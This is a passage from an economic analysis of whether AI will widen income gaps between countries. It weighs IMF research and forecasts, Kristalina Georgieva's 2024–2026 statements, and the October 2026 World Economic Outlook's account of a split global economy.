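The main objection to all these forecasts is that AI may be so cheap and easy to use that poor countries can skip stages that richer ones went through. Kenya did this with M-Pesa, a service that lets people send, save and borrow money by mobile phone without a bank branch nearby. Cerutti and colleagues discuss this example, along with the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose advanced language model reportedly needed far less computing power than its rivals. According to the newspaper *Gulf Times*, an article by the economist Michael Spence (2025) similarly argues that countries with basic infrastructure can innovate at low cost by adapting existing AI tools. Late adopters may even have an advantage. In the Vietnamese simulations, growth accelerates after adoption partly because the country goes straight to a more advanced version of the technology.

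Falling prices partly support the objection. Barhoumi and colleagues report that the cost of using certain frontier models has dropped by more than 99%. But workshop participants thought regulation, cautious managers and slow-moving organisations would hold back adoption more than price or infrastructure would.

Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, provide a partial historical test by examining how often countries with low productivity moved closer to the US level. They divided countries into four groups by total factor productivity relative to the United States, with boundaries fixed at their 1975 values, and followed them in five-year steps from 1960 to 2015, which gave 1,097 observations. A country in the lowest group, with productivity below 65% of the US level, had an 11.4% chance of leaving it within five years. At that rate, leaving takes 44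 years on average (5 ÷ 0.114). Countries left the lowest group for capital in about 16 years and the lowest group for human capital, measured mainly by schooling, in about 32, so it has evidently been easier to acquire machines and schooling than the ability to use them well.

A country can grow quickly and still remain in the lowest group, because the United States is growing too. Imam and Temple measure failure to catch up, not a fall in living standards.

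Imam and Temple found that countries with below-median human capital took 79 years on average to leave the lowest productivity group, while those above the median took 28. They also estimated the dividing line that best separated slow movers from fast ones. It fell at 68% of the US level of human capital, with average exit times of 65 years below the line and 25 years above it. The IMF's web summary leads with this second pair of figures and refers to a "human-capital threshold", which makes it sound as though catching up begins at a certain level of schooling. Imam and Temple reject that reading in the paper, and the dividing line could plausibly lie anywhere between 40% and 84% of the US level.

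The figures also don't show that schooling causes the faster exit. Once Imam and Temple controlled for each country's exact starting productivity and income, the link between human capital and leaving the lowest group almost disappeared. Countries with less schooling were also poorer and further from the boundary. With the same controls, human capital higher by a fifth of the US level was still associated with about 4% more growth in relative productivity over five years, or less than 1% a year. Imam and Temple treat schooling as a sign of broader strengths that are harder to measure, including good management, reliable data and finance for new equipment.

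They give the example of tractors in sub-Saharan Africa, which often stood idle for lack of credit, fuel and repair shops. More recently, computers, the internet and global supply chains spread widely after 1995, yet the chance of leaving the lowest productivity group within five years was 8.9%, compared with 13.0% before. The difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that wider access made catching up easier.

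Imam and Temple do not rule out leapfrogging. Mobile phones spread quickly among fishermen in Kerala, India, because they solved a specific problem by letting crews compare prices before deciding where to land their catch. AI might do the same for a clinic without a specialist or a factory without an engineer. Imam and Temple adjusted their historical probabilities in two ways to illustrate the stakes. If AI helps countries at every level to move up, the average time in the lowest group falls from 44 years to 29. If AI mainly helps countries that already have strong human capital, the average rises to 59 years, even though AI is in use everywhere. The adjustments are assumptions, so these numbers are not forecasts.

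The historical evidence is a good reason to doubt that cheap access will be enough. It is a weaker guide to how much AI can do for countries that lack expertise, because an AI system, unlike a tractor, can at least explain how to do repairs. Imam and Temple accept that AI could promote convergence by making knowledge easier to learn, check and adapt. They do not cite the 2020 AI paper, but they do cite a survey of convergence research that Papageorgiou and Paul Johnson published that year.

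### Could poorer countries lose outright?

The 2020 paper's most alarming result was a permanent fall in the poor country's GDP, caused by worsening terms of trade. None of the later estimates repeats this result. The IMF's workshop note comes closest. It warns that factories and services may return to advanced economies as robots reduce labour costs there. Countries without reliable energy, skills and institutions could then lose capital and face what Barhoumi and colleagues call "a persistent cycle of industrial decline".

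Those warnings came from a one-day discussion in which about 50 IMF staff and outside experts considered two five-year scenarios, one in which AI spreads gradually and another in which it spreads very fast. Both assumed that AI would be capable of a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks by the early 2030s, a much bigger change than in the 2025 model. The participants still expected AI to speed up growth in emerging and low-income countries, but by less than in advanced economies. A country's industry can shrink while its total output rises, but the note does not estimate how likely that is or which countries it would affect.

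The note takes its numbers on the gap between countries from Cerutti and colleagues, so it is not separate evidence for those numbers. Its discussion of international inequality does not cite the 2020 paper, although its acknowledgements thank Andrew Berg, who co-wrote that paper, for comments.

The participants were also less hopeful about migration, which the 2020 paper mentioned as a way to reduce divergence. They thought that fewer people would move from poorer to richer countries as AI reduced richer countries' demand for labour, and that very rapid automation would strengthen political pressure to restrict immigration.

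## What has the IMF told governments and the public?

Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director since 2019, has warned several times since January 2024 that AI could widen the gap between countries. She has not estimated the size of the gap in any of these warnings or mentioned the 2020 paper's result that poor countries could end up with lower output than before. In October 2026 the IMF reported that war and AI had already split the world economy. That split comes largely from energy prices and from spending on chips and data centres, so it is weak evidence for or against the 2020 prediction.

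### How the warning changed

Georgieva presented the January 2024 staff note to the public in an article that Inter Press Service reprinted as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy*. She repeated the note's argument that developing economies are less exposed to AI but also less prepared for it, and warned that over time the technology could "worsen inequality among nations". Her strongest claim, that AI will probably worsen overall inequality in most scenarios, comes in a passage about inequality within countries, though it is easy to misread as a forecast about inequality between them.

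She asked advanced economies to focus on innovation and regulation, and developing economies to invest first in digital infrastructure and digital skills. She did not mention the 2020 paper.

The following year, Georgieva (2025) said little about AI in *Opportunity in a Time of Change*, her speech before the IMF's annual meetings. She did warn that share prices were approaching the levels of the internet boom 25 years earlier, and that a crash would "make life especially tough for developing countries". She was more direct about AI at the meetings. Shalal of Reuters quoted her as saying that it might raise productivity but also become "a source of divergence within countries and across countries".

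Georgieva also said that AI could add between 0.1% and 0.8% to global growth. The Reuters report gives no source for the range. If these are annual figures, the upper end looks high compared with the IMF's own 2025 multi-country model, in which the world gains work out at roughly 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points a year.

By August 2026 she was describing unequal effects that had already begun. According to Xinhua's *Risk of falling behind on AI most profound in developing economies* (2026), she told reporters that an energy shock from the war in the Middle East and a surge in demand from AI were in a "tug of war". The outcome for each country depended on its exposure to the energy shock, its economic weaknesses and its place in the AI supply chain. The remark about developing economies in Xinhua's headline was reported without a supporting figure or study. Most of her requests on that occasion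 were about other subjects. For example, The Star's *IMF chief urges action on rising fiscal risks* (2026) quotes her call for central banks to be "laser focused" on price stability.

In Singapore on 7 October, Georgieva gave AI a larger role, describing it as "rapidly becoming a key driver of countries' relative fortunes" (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). China, India, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were benefiting, she said, but the AI boom was bypassing most other countries. It was also raising demand for energy, which pushed up the prices of fuel, fertiliser and food.

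Georgieva's article of 15 October is the fullest of the 2026 statements. She wrote that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That would leave the world economy about 5% larger than it would otherwise be, somewhat above the high case in the 2025 model. She also cited the AI Preparedness Index and wrote that advanced economies are "three times better equipped in digital infrastructure" than low-income ones.

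The gap in infrastructure is certainly large, but the index cannot show that it is threefold, because the lowest country on each indicator scores 0 even if it has some broadband. For example, if broadband subscriptions range from 10 to 50 per 100 people, a country with 20 scores 0.25 and a country with 40 scores 0.75. The second country's score is three times as high, but it has only twice as many subscriptions.

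Her comments on jobs that week are also hard to reconcile. On 13 October, in AP's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), she called the effect on employment "a slow moving tsunami" and said some of it was already visible. She estimated that AI would augment, downgrade or eliminate around 40% of jobs, treating the staff note's measure of exposure as a forecast. Two days later she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. The same article reports IMF research on Asia and the Pacific that found employers' demand fell by about 10% in highly exposed occupations, while demand for workers who can use AI grew. Her two statements could both be true if the losses are still too small or too local to affect total employment, but someone who read only one of them would be misled.

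### The "split global economy" of October 2026

The IMF covered AI in the opening chapter of its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, on global prospects. The report's two special chapters were about cost-of-living crises and corporate taxation. IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026) quotes the AI discussion at length. The IMF wrote that geopolitics and technology had together produced "a split global economy", in which some countries have a cushion and others face more expensive imports and weaker demand.

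The biggest winners make chips. Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, and the United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net imports. These are the growth rates that the IMF reported or forecast:

| Economy or group | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|
| World | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| Advanced economies | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Emerging and developing economies | 4.5% | 3.7% |
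| Taiwan | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| South Korea | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| China | 5% | 4.5% |

Some poorer countries are gaining too. The IMF expects growth of 8.4% in Vietnam and 5.2% in Malaysia, and it says data centres and the technology cycle are helping several Southeast Asian economies. India's gains come instead from strong demand at home and a busy service sector. Energy exporters outside the war zone also benefit, as the IMF had already noted in its July *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026).

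Countries that import energy and sell little to the technology industry are in the worst position. They pay more for fuel while their currencies weaken and their governments have less room to spend, and they have no AI orders to offset this. Many low-income countries are in this group, and the IMF warned that recent shocks could therefore widen income gaps across and within countries.

The most widely repeated figure is that 32 economies account for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April. It comes from the outlook, as AP reports, and Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) gives the same numbers. But it is a poor measure of AI's effect, because a few large economies always produce much of the world's growth and the count also falls when other economies shrink.

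If growing economies add 100 units of output and no economy contracts, the largest contributors must supply 95 units to reach 95% of growth. If contractions elsewhere subtract 15 units, net growth is 85, and the largest contributors reach 95% of it with about 81 units. That takes fewer countries, although none of them has grown faster. The IMF expects Saudi Arabia's economy to shrink by 3.3% in 2026 and those of Bahrain, Iraq, Kuwait and Qatar to shrink by more than 10%. If the IMF calculates the shares from net growth, as seems likely, the war explains part of the fall from 54 countries to 32.

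### How much of the split is due to energy?

Before the war, about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz. Xinhua reports that the IMF estimated closing it would have cut global growth by 0.9 percentage points in 2026 if nothing else had changed. Other producers pumped more, Gulf exporters found new routes and countries drew on their stocks, which reduced the loss to about 0.3 points. Press accounts of the outlook give no matching estimate for AI, so it is unclear exactly how much of the split is due to AI and how much to the energy shock.

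The forecasts suggest that the war matters more for the countries that are falling behind. Growth in emerging and developing economies is forecast to fall by 0.8 percentage points in 2026 and then recover to 4.4% in 2027. Hou (2026) reports in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai that the regions directly affected by the conflict drive this dip and recovery. The IMF assumes that the strait will reopen in March 2027.

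Even in 2026, poorer economies as a group are growing faster than rich ones. Their lead was 2.5 percentage points in 2025, shrinks to 1.6 in 2026 and returns to about 2.5 in 2027. By this measure, the war and the AI boom have slowed convergence without reversing it. But the measure overstates poorer countries' progress, because it counts total output even though their populations grow faster, and because China and India weigh heavily in the group. A low-income country that imports its fuel could easily be falling behind while the group as a whole catches up.

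AI also contributes to the energy squeeze, as Georgieva said in Singapore, but her October article cites a forecast that data centres will use only 3% of the world's electricity in 2030. That is small compared with the loss of a major oil route, and the IMF's assumption that oil will cost about 41% more in 2026 than in 2025 mostly reflects the war.

### Does the boom test the 2020 argument?

Alonso and colleagues asked what happens once machines become better substitutes for workers, whereas the winners of 2026 are mostly benefiting from selling the machines. Taiwan's exports grow when an American company buys chips, whether or not those chips ever replace anyone. Georgieva makes a similar distinction in her October article, where she calls the current boom a positive demand shock and hopes that higher productivity will follow as a positive supply shock.

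That second stage has barely begun. The IMF noted that studies find large productivity gains in particular tasks, while data for whole economies show "relatively modest effects." AI hardware trade has grown as a share of world GDP, but more because of higher prices than larger quantities. If AI has not yet changed productivity much, its long-run effect on the gap between countries cannot have shown up either.

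The boom complicates the 2020 paper's model of one rich country and one poor one. Taiwan and South Korea fit the model's rich country, which makes the machines. Vietnam and Malaysia are poorer but have found places in the supply chain, a role that is not in the model. Low-income energy importers resemble the model's poor country more closely because their terms of trade are getting worse, but the cause is that their imports cost more, whereas in the 2020 paper the poor country's exports lose value.

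A boom could test the capital-flows part of the argument first, because in the model heavy investment in the rich country draws savings out of the poor one. Investment is heavy now, and Georgieva wrote that hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, have gone from less than 1% of investment-grade bond issuance to 10% in two years. In Singapore she also mentioned large and growing foreign holdings of US shares.

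Neither fact shows that the money comes from poorer countries, and Georgieva's statements and the published accounts of the October outlook give no other evidence that it does. In its October 2025 policy agenda, the IMF identified China and the euro area as the main sources of excess surpluses and the United States as the main deficit country. Surplus countries lend abroad, so by that account much of the money flowing to the United States comes from large economies that are not among the world's poorest. Atlantic Council (2026) reports that global imbalances are approaching their highest levels in 150 years, but the IMF measure it cites adds together every country's surplus or deficit, so a rise in the total does not show whether low-income countries are lending more.

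Hou reports the IMF's warning that market stress could send investors towards safe assets, which would raise borrowing costs and weaken currencies in emerging economies. That outflow would result from a fall in markets rather than an investment boom in rich countries. Either kind of outflow could hurt poorer countries, but only one during a boom would support the argument that Papageorgiou and his co-authors made.

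### From skills to stability

In 2020 the advice was to raise productivity and skills early. In 2024 Georgieva again recommended improving skills and added digital infrastructure.

In her October 2025 speech, which was about growth in general, Georgieva recommended secure property rights, the rule of law, good data and workable bankruptcy rules. She said that business-friendly reforms and progress on Africa's free trade area could raise GDP per person in the median African country by over 10%. Low-income countries gain far less from AI, 2.7%, in the high case of the 2025 model. The two estimates come from different exercises, and the first is for GDP per person, but they suggest that a finance minister in a poor country should not let preparations for AI crowd out ordinary reform.

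By October 2026, Georgieva was putting stability first, asking governments in her article to contain financial risks from the AI boom, keep inflation down and strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. AI adoption came second and now included electricity supply as well as digital infrastructure and skills. Help for workers came third, through training, unemployment insurance and tax systems that neither overly favour nor obstruct automation. At the plenary session a day later, she urged finance ministers to cut deficits decisively and central banks to keep policy tight where inflation persists, according to Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom at Bangkok* (2026).

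These requests conflict for a low-income country, because power lines, broadband and training cost money and the same government is supposed to be reducing its debt. Georgieva acknowledged that policymakers will face "hard choices". For sub-Saharan Africa, she suggested attracting private finance with a better business climate and targeted government subsidies and guarantees. This spreads the cost but leaves the state with some of the risk.

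World Bank president Ajay Banga raised a concern at the same session similar to the concern in the 2020 paper about work for Africa's growing labour force. He said that 1.2 billion young people in developing countries will reach working age over the next decade, against a projected 420 million new jobs. He proposed skills, infrastructure, digital connections and entrepreneurship as remedies. Xinhua's account does not link the shortfall to automation.

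### Who would share the gains?

Papageorgiou wrote publicly about AI again in December 2023, in the magazine article that called generative AI's effect on different countries uncertain. Most of that article is about inequality within countries. Berg and colleagues asked "who owns AI", because income shifts towards the owners of capital when machines can replace workers more easily. They wrote that society might eventually be better off, but that many people's real wages could fall during a transition that might last decades.

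They also discussed market power, which the 2020 model left out. Developing leading AI systems takes money and data that few companies have, so those companies can charge other industries for the technology and keep a growing share of income. They might also buy up competitors or influence regulation. Georgieva's 2026 article also describes the AI industry as highly concentrated, but she treats this mainly as a danger to financial stability. The magazine lists Berg and colleagues' article next to an undated podcast with Berg and Papageorgiou, *Impact of AI on Developing Economies*.

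Papageorgiou and his co-authors thought in 2020 that large transfers between countries were much less plausible than transfers within them. In these statements, Georgieva does not directly address that point or propose sharing the gains from AI across borders. In October 2025 she spoke of the "regrettable decline" in rich countries' aid to the neediest and recommended "more self-help", including tax revenue of at least 15% of GDP. A year later she offered the IMF's policy advice, training and, when necessary, financial support.

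Her 2026 article also gives a reason to doubt the easier kind of redistribution. She wrote that AI could reduce income from labour, and so erode the tax base, just as governments need money to protect people who lose out. A low-income country that rents its AI from a foreign company may find it even harder to raise that money, because much of the profit will arise where the country cannot tax it.
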